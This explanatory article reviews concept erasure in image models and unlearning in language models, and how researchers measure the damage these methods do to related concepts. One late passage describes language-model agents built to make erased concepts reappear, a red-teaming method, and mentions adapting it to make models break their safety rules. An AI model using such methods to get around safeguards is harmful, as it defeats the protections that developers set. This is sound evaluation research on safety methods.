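# Damage to related concepts when an AI model is made to avoid one

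## What does it mean to make a model avoid a concept?

Concept suppression is any intervention that makes an AI model avoid something its developer does not want from it, such as nudity, the style of a living painter, or directions for making a pathogen more dangerous. Image-model researchers usually use the term "concept erasure" for changing a model's weights or internal computation so that it no longer draws the unwanted thing. Language-model researchers use "unlearning" for changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. The target is the concept the model should avoid. Collateral damage is loss of ability on concepts the developer meant to keep.

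Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, used a method called MACE to erase "cat" from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model. When they then asked for a tiger on a rocky outcrop, with mountains and a blue sky, the new picture kept parts of the scene but had no animal in it. The loss was milder over a larger set of prompts. An automatic classifier recognized the tiger in 100% of the original model's tiger images and in 86% of those made after the erasure. For panthers, the rate fell from 84% to 45%, while for houses and hot-air balloons it stayed at 100%.

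### How the models work

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion as having three parts: a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each word. Image generation then starts from random noise. At each step, the denoising network estimates the noise in the current picture and the program subtracts some of it. After many steps, an image remains. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, which the decoder expands into pixels at the end.

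The prompt influences this process through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each layer compares every region of the half-finished picture with every word vector, and the better the match, the more that word contributes to that region. Gandikota and colleagues call the cross-attention weights a gateway to the prompt. Other layers supply the features of a car, for example, whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt.

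The program also exaggerates the effect of the prompt, a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + α × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When α is above 1, the picture moves further towards the prompt than the network alone would move it. Several suppression methods use the same formula with the sign reversed.

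A language model takes the text so far, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The question and the answer pass through the same layers, so a language model has no counterpart to an image model's cross-attention gateway, and edits that rely on that gateway have no obvious equivalent.

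Both kinds of model represent whatever they are processing as vectors of activations, each with hundreds or thousands of numbers. The space of these vectors is called the representation space, and training tends to place similar things close together in it. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

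Suppose a model represents concepts in two dimensions, with cat at (4, 3), tiger at (3, 4) and teapot at (−3, 4), so that each vector has length 5. The cosine similarity of cat and tiger is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96, and that of cat and teapot is 0. If an engineer removes each vector's component along the cat direction, the teapot vector does not change, but the tiger vector shrinks from length 5 to 1.4. Real models have many more dimensions in which cat and tiger can differ, and most methods are less crude than this, but the example shows why removing a concept can do more damage to concepts close to it.

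### Ways to suppress a concept

The earliest place a developer can intervene is the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered explicit images out of the data and trained again, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. The filtering only partly worked. On a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Filters can also be very broad. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that OpenAI left every picture with a person in it out of the training data for its early image model GLIDE.

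Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), keeps a frozen copy of the model. For prompts that name the target, it trains the new weights to reproduce the noise estimate that the frozen copy would give if guidance pushed it away from the target. AdvUnlearn extends this method by searching for prompts that bring the target back and training the text encoder to resist them. It also uses a set of unrelated prompts to maintain image quality.

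Closed-form editing also changes weights, but by solving an equation instead of training. UCE, the method of *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), computes new cross-attention weights that make the target's name act like some other text (often an empty prompt) while preserving a list of chosen concepts. MACE, the method in the tiger example, first trains a small add-on module for each target and then merges the modules with a closed-form step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that MACE can handle up to 100 concepts at once but does not work on autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds text. Most research on concept erasure concerns Stable Diffusion and its relatives. Commercial systems have partly moved to other designs. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes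 image generation built into the language model itself.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model generates. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that makes a third noise estimate at each step, based on a text listing unwanted things such as violence and nudity. It pushes the picture away from that estimate wherever the user's prompt is leading towards it. Projection methods remove a direction from the model's internal vectors, as in the cat and teapot example. The raw direction for a target concept mixes features specific to that concept with visual structure it shares with others. CARE, a recent projection method from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), uses a small bank of concepts worth keeping to compute a direction that removes less of the shared structure.

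A common unlearning method for language models is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning; Li et al., 2024). It trains a few middle layers so that text about the target produces activations pointing in a random direction. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) applies the idea to the text encoder of an image model.

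Finally, a developer can leave the knowledge in the model and control what reaches the user. Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests, and filters are separate programs that check requests or outputs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a product that combines such filters with filtered training data. A language model checks each request against policy before generation begins, and a monitoring model inspects the inputs and the finished image. On test prompts written to elicit sexual images, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models, produced a harmless image 10.4% of the time. The filters blocked 89.1% of the attempts and missed 0.52%.

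A filter does not change the part of the system that generates pictures, so it cannot make a picture of a tiger look worse. The only collateral damage it can cause is withholding pictures that it should have let through.

### Synonyms, neighbors and general quality

A developer who erases "cat" presumably wants kittens and tabbies gone too, because otherwise a user could still get a cat by asking for a kitten. The spread of suppression to synonyms and subtypes is therefore intended generalization, and a method that doesn't achieve it has failed. A concept like "tiger", which is close to the target but should survive, is a neighbor.

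*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of concepts to define exactly which should be erased and which preserved. The erase set contains the target and everything below it in the tree, so erasing "car" should also remove "red car". The preserve set contains everything else. Neighbors are concepts in the preserve set that are close to the target. One measure of closeness the paper uses is the cosine similarity between the text encoder's vectors for the two concepts' names.

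The figures for "cat" from Amara and colleagues show how hard it is to make erasure generalize without damaging related concepts. MACE cut recognizable kittens from 100% to 31% but also removed some tigers. Receler, a method that inserts small trained "eraser" layers after the cross-attention layers, cut kittens to 2% but also cut tigers to 27%. AdvUnlearn kept tigers at 99% but left kittens at 87%, which looks more like a failure to generalize than like precision. Related concepts can also be damaged while remaining recognizable. Amara and colleagues found misplaced body parts and blurred or shrunken animals in images that still showed the right species.

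General loss of quality is a separate problem because it affects concepts unrelated to the target. Lee and colleagues saw this when they applied the random-direction idea to the first block of the text encoder. The rate of nudity on a set of risky prompts fell from 24.81% to 0.75%, but the model also became much worse at following captions of everyday scenes. On those captions, the standard score for the match between text and image dropped from 0.310 to 0.187. Their explanation is that early layers hold basic features that many concepts share, so an edit there distorts far more than the target. They got better results by training the same block to change the output of the encoder's last block, where the meaning of the whole prompt has formed.

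A test on random captions will probably reveal that a model draws everything slightly worse, but it may show almost nothing if the model can no longer draw panthers and can still draw houses.

### Four ways of being close

Concepts can be close in several ways, and the test by Amara and colleagues covers four kinds of relationship. Some concepts look alike, such as cats and tigers or bees and wasps. Painters can have similar styles without sharing subjects. After Degas was erased, for example, the model's imitations of Mary Cassatt changed noticeably. In a text model, the nearest equivalent is closeness of meaning, as between research on dangerous viruses and research on vaccines.

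The third relationship is hierarchical, a term the studies use differently. Amara and colleagues pair siblings, which are concepts in the same broader category, such as goldfish and guppies or crocodiles and alligators. Saha and colleagues also include parents and children, as in "vehicle", "car" and "red car". Erasing a concept should remove its children but leave its siblings intact. Its parent can survive only in part. After "red car" is erased, the model should still draw cars, but it should no longer draw a red one, which might have been a proper response to a request for a car before.

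The last kind of closeness is co-occurrence. People often mention locks and keys together, even though a lock does not look like a key and is not a type of key. The two therefore often appear together in the training data, and an edit aimed at one may also affect the other.

Real pairs of concepts are often related in several of these ways. Tigers look like cats and belong to the same family, so an experiment on that pair alone cannot show which relationship caused the damage. Not all four relationships apply to language models. Biology and medicine share vocabulary, facts and a place in the same hierarchy, but a text-only model cannot confuse them by appearance because it does not process images.

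### Is a marble Venus nudity?

Everything so far assumes that one can tell the target from its neighbors. A dictionary is enough to distinguish cats from tigers, but not nudity from its neighbors. Amara and colleagues list the Venus de Milo as a neighbor of "nudity", so by their standard a model that can no longer draw the statue has been damaged. Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge images against a written policy prohibiting visible breasts and buttocks. It gave a generated image of a white nude female statue 1 out of 5, the score for a severe violation. By that standard, a model that still draws such a statue has not learned to avoid nudity.

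Automatic nudity detectors raise the same problem. For their main set of risky prompts, Lee and colleagues counted exposed male and female breasts and genitals, and for other prompts they added buttocks and the anus. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also includes exposed feet, armpits and bellies, so a picture of an ordinary day at the beach counts as a failure of erasure.

Companies' rules on nudity also differ. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) compared the published rules of five providers in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*. All five banned explicit nudity, but only OpenAI and Midjourney mentioned non-explicit nudity. In practice, all five models the researchers tested rejected any prompt containing the word "nude", even a request for an image of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Some of these models would produce a version of Botticelli's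 *Birth of Venus* with some nudity if the prompt left out that word.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a model made to avoid nudity should still produce artistic nudes. Riccio et al. (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, start from the position that artistic nudity should count as safe, but concede that any rule for separating art from pornography oversimplifies. A company that serves children may prefer to block nude statues rather than risk showing pornography. Schramowski and colleagues offer their method in four strengths because a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements.

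Where the target concept ends and related concepts begin is partly a policy choice, so more measurement will not settle it. Any figure for the collateral damage of erasing nudity depends on whether the researchers decided beforehand to count statues, bellies and bare feet as nudity. An art school and the maker of a children's app would decide differently, so the same model could be acceptable to only one of them.

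## How is damage to related concepts measured?

Once a developer has decided what counts as the target and what counts as a neighbor, measuring the damage is mostly a matter of subtraction. A researcher asks the original model for a tiger, asks the altered model for a tiger in the same words, scores both pictures and takes the difference. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, average this difference over several seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the starting noise of a picture):

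damage to a neighbor = average over seeds of (score before suppression − score after)

If a classifier recognizes the tiger in 90% of the pictures before the change to the model and 60% after, the damage is 30 percentage points. A negative result means that the concept improved. When Benitez Pereira and colleagues removed "football field" from Stable Diffusion, its pictures of pharmacies matched their prompt better than before. The result depends heavily on which related concepts are tested and how the pictures are scored.

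### Choosing the neighbors

A concept tree supplies the target's siblings, but only for subjects where somebody has built a tree. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead finds related concepts with CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors in one shared space, where a picture and its caption should lie close together. For each of 33 targets, it uses the 100 words from WordNet, a large database of English words, that CLIP placed closest to the target. For Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the list includes other cartoon characters but also bananas and lemons, which few people would have thought of. The original model drew a recognizable banana in eight of ten attempts, but in only two of ten after ESD had erased Pikachu.

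Language models can also suggest neighbors. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, covers 206 targets across everyday objects, celebrities, art styles, logos and unsafe content. For most targets, it tests the five most similar concepts of the same type, as suggested by ChatGPT. It also tests 10 or 15 randomly chosen concepts for comparison. After ESD erased an object, recognition of similar objects fell by 19.9 points and recognition of random objects fell by 6.6, so about two thirds of the loss was specific to the neighbors.

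Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (*To Erase, or Not to Erase*, 2026) object that lists of related concepts from people, language models or CLIP ignore how a word acts inside the image generator. They instead take the difference between the generator's noise estimates with and without a prompt, which guidance amplifies, and rank words by how similarly they steer the image. They use the ranking to decide what to erase and what to protect, but an evaluator could also use it to choose test concepts.

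Since no theory reliably predicts which pairs of concepts will interfere, Benitez Pereira and colleagues remove each concept in a set and test all the others. Doing this for 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes with three removal methods took 900 altered models and 360,000 images. Few developers could run a test this large for every release.

However the list is made, a person needs to check it and remove synonyms and subtypes of the target, because the model is meant to lose those too. Benitez Pereira and colleagues give the example of "George W. Bush" and "the USA president during 9/11", which cannot both be on a list of separate concepts.

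### Generating, detecting and subtracting

Pictures generated before and after the model is changed should share their prompts and seeds, because even an unchanged model gives different pictures from different seeds. Benitez Pereira and colleagues discovered late that their pictures of people and scenes did not share seeds, and they could correct the mistake only for dog breeds. The mismatched seeds made their results noisier, especially in pixel-by-pixel comparisons.

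Prompt wording seems to matter less, although the check was small. Ten different prompts for each of ten scenes gave much the same results as a single prompt. The exception was a basketball court. After "football field" was replaced with the moon, most prompts for a basketball court produced a court contaminated by the moon, but prompts for a crowded court produced normal ones.

Next, something has to decide whether the concept is there. For images, the usual choices are:

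- an object classifier, which assigns labels from a fixed list;
- CLIP classification, which picks the candidate name whose vector lies closest to the picture's;
- visual question answering, in which a vision-language model answers a question such as "Is there a tiger in this picture?"

For language models, researchers mostly use accuracy on multiple-choice quizzes. A model that has lost all knowledge of a subject still gets about 25% of four-option questions right by guessing. Researchers also use perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

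Detectors may make more mistakes on an altered model's pictures than on the original's. In the supplement to *EMMA*, Wei and colleagues compared three detectors' labels with labels that people had assigned by hand. They measured overlap, the number of labels that both lists contain divided by the number that appear in either. For the object classifier, overlap fell from 0.97 on the original model's pictures to 0.68 on pictures from models with an erased object. For CLIP, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for related concepts, since the altered models' pictures came from prompts for the erased object itself, some of them indirect descriptions. Still, part of a measured drop may be detector error, and hand-labeling a sample of pictures from both models would help check for it.

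CLIP scores can miss damage to related concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with the text half of a CLIP model, and researchers often score its pictures with the same model. If that model barely distinguishes two concepts, the generator may draw one in place of the other and the score will hardly fall. The test is even less independent when researchers also use CLIP to choose the related concepts, as Moon and colleagues did. A classifier trained on labeled photographs, or a vision network trained without captions, does not share this weakness.

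A yes-or-no detector also misses damage that leaves the concept recognizable. In one of Moon and colleagues' examples, after MACE erased Pikachu from a model, the model still drew a banana, but in the wrong color. Comparing each picture with the one the original model produces from the same seed would catch this, but it would also count harmless changes, such as a banana moved to the left. There is still no good substitute for having people check the pictures for distortion.

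The last step is to subtract each concept's baseline, which is its score in the original model. Skipping this step can reverse a conclusion. After MACE had erased a logo, Wei and colleagues found similar logos in only 34.7% of the pictures that should have shown them. After it had erased an object, they found similar objects in 79.4%. The original model's scores were 39.2% for logos and 94.5% for objects, so the loss was larger for objects (15.1 points) than for logos (4.5 points). Subtraction can still understate the damage to concepts that the original model draws poorly, because a concept that starts at 39% cannot lose more than 39 points. It is better to exclude such concepts beforehand, as Wei and colleagues did with celebrities that Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably.

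### Why FID and CLIPScore miss local damage

Many studies do not test related concepts separately. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), for example, measures what the model has kept with two overall scores, both computed on ordinary captions.

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures, usually real photographs and the model's output. A program passes each picture through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records a vector of its features. It then computes the mean μ of each set and its covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together:

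FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values are better. The formula does not include the prompt, so a convincing photograph of bare rocks raises the value only slightly, even if the user asked for a tiger on the rocks.

CLIPScore compares each picture with its prompt. It is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the two, averaged over all the pairs. But if a prompt mentions a tiger, rocks, mountains and a blue sky, a picture that lacks only the tiger still matches most of the prompt.

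Averaging hides more. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 concepts, of which ten are neighbors that lose 30 points each, while the other 990 lose nothing. The average loss is

(10 × 30 + 990 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.3 points

The average drops by about 0.3 points. With ten pictures per concept and a recognition rate near 90%, the standard error of the average is also about 0.3 points, so the drop is indistinguishable from chance. The average for the ten neighbors alone falls by 30 points.

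Moon and colleagues measured both kinds of damage on the same models. These are their averages for ten erased celebrities:

| Model | Pictures still showing the target | Neighbors drawn correctly | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.8% | 48.2% | 13.20 |
| UCE | 0.1% | 37.1% | 13.71 |
| MACE | 0.2% | 24.1% | 12.98 |
| ESD | 8.5% | 20.4% | 14.00 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 1.2% | 37.8% | 15.75 |

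MACE slightly improved the model's FID, while Safe Latent Diffusion worsened it the most of the four methods. Yet MACE halved the share of neighboring concepts drawn correctly, and Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it the least. Wei and colleagues found the same mismatch for ESD. When ESD erased objects, recognition of similar objects fell from 94.5% to 74.6%, but FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81.

Combining FID with a measure of removal does not help it detect damage to related concepts. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur propose a balance score whose preservation half is 1 / (1 + log(1 + FID)). Across all of Moon and colleagues' targets, ESD raised the average FID from 13.2 to 14.5 and lowered the average share of neighbors drawn correctly from 59.2% to 26.0%. With natural logarithms, that change in FID lowers the preservation half only from 0.274 to 0.267.

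FID can be useful if researchers compute it separately for each kept concept. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* does this, so readers can see individual scores for Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and dogs after Snoopy is erased. These scores also reflect some distortions that a yes-or-no detector would miss.

### Knowledge holes in language models

Standard language benchmarks have the same weakness. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards.

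One test of the RMU method started with 200 passages from the forget set, the biology text the model should lose. Five keywords were extracted from each passage, and a language model wrote harmless questions around them. Another language model then discarded invalid questions and any whose answer the forget set might contain. Only 105 of 1,000 questions remained, which suggests that automatically generated questions about related concepts need a lot of filtering. A language model graded the answers to the remaining questions from 1 to 10.

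Three more methods, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD, were tested on a forget set of 50 harmful question-and-answer samples, with 161 related questions. LLMU and GAKL train the model to make the unwanted text less probable, and NPOGD treats unwanted answers as rejected ones. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

| Method | Grade on related questions | Answers with the lowest grade, after | MMLU accuracy |
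|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |
| GAKL | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| LLMU | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| NPOGD | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 53.5% → 53.6% |

The lowest grade usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. After RMU, for example, the model could not explain coherently how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

Some of the contrast may come from the format, since writing a good paragraph is harder than choosing among four options. MT-Bench, a general test with open-ended questions and the same 1–10 scale, helps separate the effect of format from that of closeness to the target. RMU lost only 0.30 points on MT-Bench, against 3.35 on the related questions, so closeness to the target seems to be the main reason. LLMU lost 1.62 and 3.81 points respectively, which suggests considerable general damage as well.

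Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even rose for these three methods. But the researchers had also used TruthfulQA as the retain set, the examples that training is meant to preserve. A test that overlaps with the retain set can make a method look better than it is.

Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly, and kept only the most successful ones. After RMU, the answers to 98.7% of the final 75 questions received the lowest grade. Because the researchers selected these questions for failure, the result shows that the model has many different gaps in what it can answer, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one. The 45.7% figure is closer to an ordinary failure rate, because the researchers wrote the questions behind it without looking at the unlearned model's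 answers.

In *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, You, Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar holes in models that answer questions about pictures. Their neighboring questions call for answers that share the form of the unwanted answers but not the subject. If the forget set contains step-by-step instructions for something dangerous, they test the model on step-by-step instructions for something harmless. RMU lowered the answer quality of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, by more than 79% on these questions, while the model's scores on general benchmarks fell only modestly. Some newer evaluations routinely include nearby questions. For example, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds a set of "boundary" questions to the usual tests of removal and general knowledge.

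### Comparing methods at equal removal

A method that barely suppresses the target will usually do little damage. In Moon and colleagues' tests on unsafe content, UCE lowered the share of neighbors drawn correctly only from 60.9% to 57.1%, while ESD lowered it to 12.4%. But UCE had hardly removed any unsafe content, which still appeared in 60.3% of its pictures, compared with 64.7% for the original model and 34.3% for ESD. The celebrity results are a fairer comparison because UCE and MACE both removed the target almost completely. In that test, the share of neighbors drawn correctly fell by 11 points with UCE and 24 with MACE.

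A similar problem occurs in language models. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) compares methods by how much of the unwanted information still leaks out. The method with the least leakage, 38%, left the model with a perplexity of 79 on text it should have retained, so the model was more or less broken. Another method, with 47% leakage, left the model with a perplexity of 3.3.

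The best way to compare methods is to run each at several strengths and plot how much related ability the model keeps against how much of the target it loses. The resulting curve shows the retain-forget trade-off, so a reader can see which method does better at whatever level of removal matters. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) does this with five runs per method, averaging the kept ability at matching levels of forgetting. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reduces the curve to the area under it, which makes methods easy to rank but can hide where two curves cross.

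Another approach compares how much unlearning methods remove when they all perform equally well on the material to be kept. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) does this by blending a model's weights from before and after unlearning, adjusting the proportions until the methods match. *GRU* (2025) reports removal at three levels of retained performance: 85%, 90% and 95%. To account for damage to related concepts, the material to be kept should include them. If it covers only general knowledge, two methods can match on it and still differ widely on concepts related to the target.

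Sometimes a fair comparison is impossible. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birthplaces of invented people and then tried to remove some of them. He set three conditions in advance: at most 15% accuracy on the removed facts, at least 80% of the original accuracy on the kept ones, and perplexity on general text no more than 1.2 times its starting value. Gradient difference, a common method, did not meet all three on either model. RMU met them on one model, and only after extra training. Benitez Pereira and colleagues adjusted the settings of three image methods by hand to try to equalize removal, but the amounts removed still differed widely. Reporting such failures is more informative than comparing the methods anyway.

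Shared software should make comparisons easier to repeat. *eval-unlearn* (2026) tests image-model methods on the same base model with nine standard measures and publishes the settings with the results.

### Searching for failures with agents

Fixed lists of related concepts reveal only the damage somebody thought to look for. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that devises its own tests. One language-model agent uses summaries of earlier research to propose a way to make an erased concept reappear, and another criticizes the proposal. A third agent writes and runs the code. A detector then checks the pictures, and a summary of the outcome feeds into the next round. The system found 4.3% more failures than the strongest of five other automated approaches.

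Xue and colleagues have used it to test whether the target is gone, but have not yet used it to test whether the neighbors have survived. By changing a few components, they adapted it to get language models to break their safety rules, so a version that looks for damaged neighbors seems feasible. Its detector would have to recognize when a harmless concept is missing or distorted, and the original model would have to pass the same test first. A search that keeps only failures can show where the damage is, but estimating how common it is requires a sample of neighbors chosen without regard to the outcome. The same caution applies to Ko and colleagues' 98.7%.

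## What happens to similar objects, artists and characters in image models?

Two benchmarks test related concepts directly. Amara and colleagues built EraseBench, the source of the cat and tiger figures above. Saha and colleagues built SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), which uses the concept tree described earlier. Both teams found damage to concepts the model was meant to keep, but the amounts differed widely. UCE reduced recognition of lookalikes by about 2 points in EraseBench and recognition of kept concepts by about 25 points in SEE.

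### Lookalikes, painters, siblings and pairs

EraseBench contains over 100 concepts. Amara and colleagues collected them with the help of a language model and the category tree of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs, and dropped any that existing image models struggled to draw. Their main comparison has four groups of targets:

- ten objects or animals with lookalikes, such as goats and ibexes;
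- 15 painters with similar painters;
- eight concepts with siblings in the same category, such as lattes and espressos;
- ten concepts that people often mention together with another, such as locks and keys.

The researchers erased one target at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of five methods, then generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per concept. They used CLIP to label each picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label matched the concept in the prompt.

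| Method | Erased object | Its lookalikes | Erased painter | Similar painters | Partner in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

Visually similar concepts lost 19 to 21 points with four of the methods. Painters usually lost more, dropping 42 points with AdvUnlearn and 46 with Receler. Concepts in the same category fell from 92.1% to 66.9% with MACE, 60.1% with AdvUnlearn and 36.7% with Receler. These differences do not show which kind of similarity leads to the most damage, because each group contains different concepts.

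The averages also hide large differences between concepts in the same group, which Amara and colleagues report in their supplement. After "goldfish" was erased, four methods still produced recognizable clownfish at least 95% of the time, but Receler did so only 19% of the time. The rate for guppies fell from 65% to between 15% and 39% with all five methods. UCE had the mildest effect on average, but using it to erase "goat" cut the rate of recognizable sheep from 99% to 37%.

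The effect of erasing "lock" on keys is the clearest sign that co-occurrence alone can spread damage. Keys look nothing like locks, but the share of recognizable keys fell from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method. Other pairs are less informative. For example, pens and pencils often appear together but also look alike, so either relationship could explain an effect of one on the other.

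CLIP is a questionable measure here because Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses it to encode prompts. Amara and colleagues therefore ran a second check on three methods and four targets (cat, goat, goldfish and Van Gogh). They had Gemini 1.5, a language model that accepts pictures, write questions about each prompt and answer them from the generated picture. For prompts about concepts the model should have kept, the share of correct answers fell from 77.6% to 74.3% with UCE, 68.6% with AdvUnlearn and 67.9% with MACE. All three drops were statistically significant.

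The order changed on questions about whether a lookalike was present. The original model scored 89.0%, AdvUnlearn 83.1%, UCE 80.3% and MACE 67.1%. The second judge's scores therefore confirm the damage, but UCE's lead over AdvUnlearn depends on the test.

### Recognizable but badly drawn

Amara and colleagues measured visible distortions, such as a tiger's misplaced legs, which recognition rates do not measure. They used a model trained on people's ratings of generated pictures, which gives a higher artifact score to pictures with fewer distortions. Erasing "cat" lowered the score for related animals from 87.7 to 74.6 with AdvUnlearn, 73.5 with MACE and 72.4 with UCE. UCE therefore had the lowest artifact score, although it best preserved recognition on average. Erasing "goat" or "goldfish" lowered the scores by 8 to 14 points.

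The same model also rates how attractive a picture is. For "cat" this rating fell by 7 to 9 points, but for "lock" it rose slightly with all three methods, even though the pictures had more distortions.

People also noticed the decline. Eleven participants each compared 50 pairs of pictures of related concepts, with one picture in each pair from the original model and the other from a model edited with UCE. They tended to prefer the original for overall quality and for having fewer distortions, but were closer to neutral on which picture fitted its label better. This matches the automatic scores, where concepts usually remained identifiable after UCE but the pictures were worse. Another nine people judged AdvUnlearn and also mostly preferred the original.

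The participants in the UCE study came from the researchers' own institution, and both groups were small. But the pictures in each pair were in random order, and the result points in the same direction as the artifact scores.

Quality also depended on which concepts were erased together. Related concepts had an average artifact score of 78.3 when the target was erased along with its synonyms, 71.9 when it was erased alone, and 71.4 when it was erased with an unrelated target. One possible reason is that synonyms specify the target more clearly, though the experiment did not test this.

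### Is UCE gentler or just weaker?

UCE left the erased object recognizable in 41.8% of pictures, about five times as often as Receler. Its small effect on lookalikes may therefore be due to incomplete erasure. The object results cannot rule out that UCE would damage lookalikes as much as Receler does if a developer strengthened the edit until the target remained in only 8% of pictures.

The comparison is fairer for painters, because UCE and MACE left the erased painter recognizable about equally often when prompts named him (21.1% and 20.2%). Recognition of similar painters was 61.0% with UCE and 49.2% with MACE. The two methods were still not perfectly matched, because MACE removed more of the erased painter's style. When prompts described that style without naming him, recognition was 52.2% with UCE and 36.7% with MACE.

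The strongest evidence for UCE comes from the pairs, where it removed at least as much as ESD and did less damage. Amara and colleagues score each method by the harmonic mean of three percentages: pictures without the target, pictures without its synonyms, and pictures in which the target's partner is recognizable. These scores imply that the target remained in about 19% of pictures with UCE and about 21% with ESD. UCE also removed more of the synonyms. The partner was recognizable in 86.1% of UCE's pictures and 70.6% of ESD's.

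Removing a concept more thoroughly does not always do more damage to related ones. ESD and Receler harmed similar-looking objects about equally, but ESD left three times as many erased objects recognizable, so Receler was the better method for objects.

### SEE: 79 objects in different colors, sizes and materials

SEE starts with 79 everyday objects, from cars to toothbrushes, in 11 broad categories. Saha and colleagues combined each object with three sizes, three colors and three materials. A prompt can leave out the size, color or material, so each object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", for a total of 5,056. The researchers generated four pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with versions altered by six methods.

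The six methods include RECE, another closed-form method, and SPM, which adds a small trained module for each target and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the results with CLIP as the judge. Using three vision-language models as judges gave similar figures.

| Method | Target and its variants still recognized | Kept concepts recognized | Attribute leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
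| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

These figures make it hard to attribute UCE's advantage over MACE, ESD and SPM to weak removal. UCE removed nearly as much as MACE and scored 11 points higher on preservation. It beat ESD and SPM on both measures.

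Saha and colleagues plotted the results against two measures of distance from the target. The first was the cosine similarity of the text encoder's vectors. The second was the number of attributes that must be added, removed or changed to turn one phrase into the other, so "red car" and "small red car" are one step apart. With every method, the closer a kept concept was to the target, the less likely it was to survive. When the target was "cup", for example, the share of recognizable wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47% across the four methods compared.

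Concepts that should have disappeared showed the same pattern. The methods suppressed the target and its closest variants well, but longer descriptions often still produced the concept. After "bird" was erased, the models could still draw a red bird. Suppression seems to weaken with distance from the target, whether or not a concept is meant to be erased. A stronger edit might suppress more of the distant variants, but it would probably also harm more of the related concepts that should be kept.

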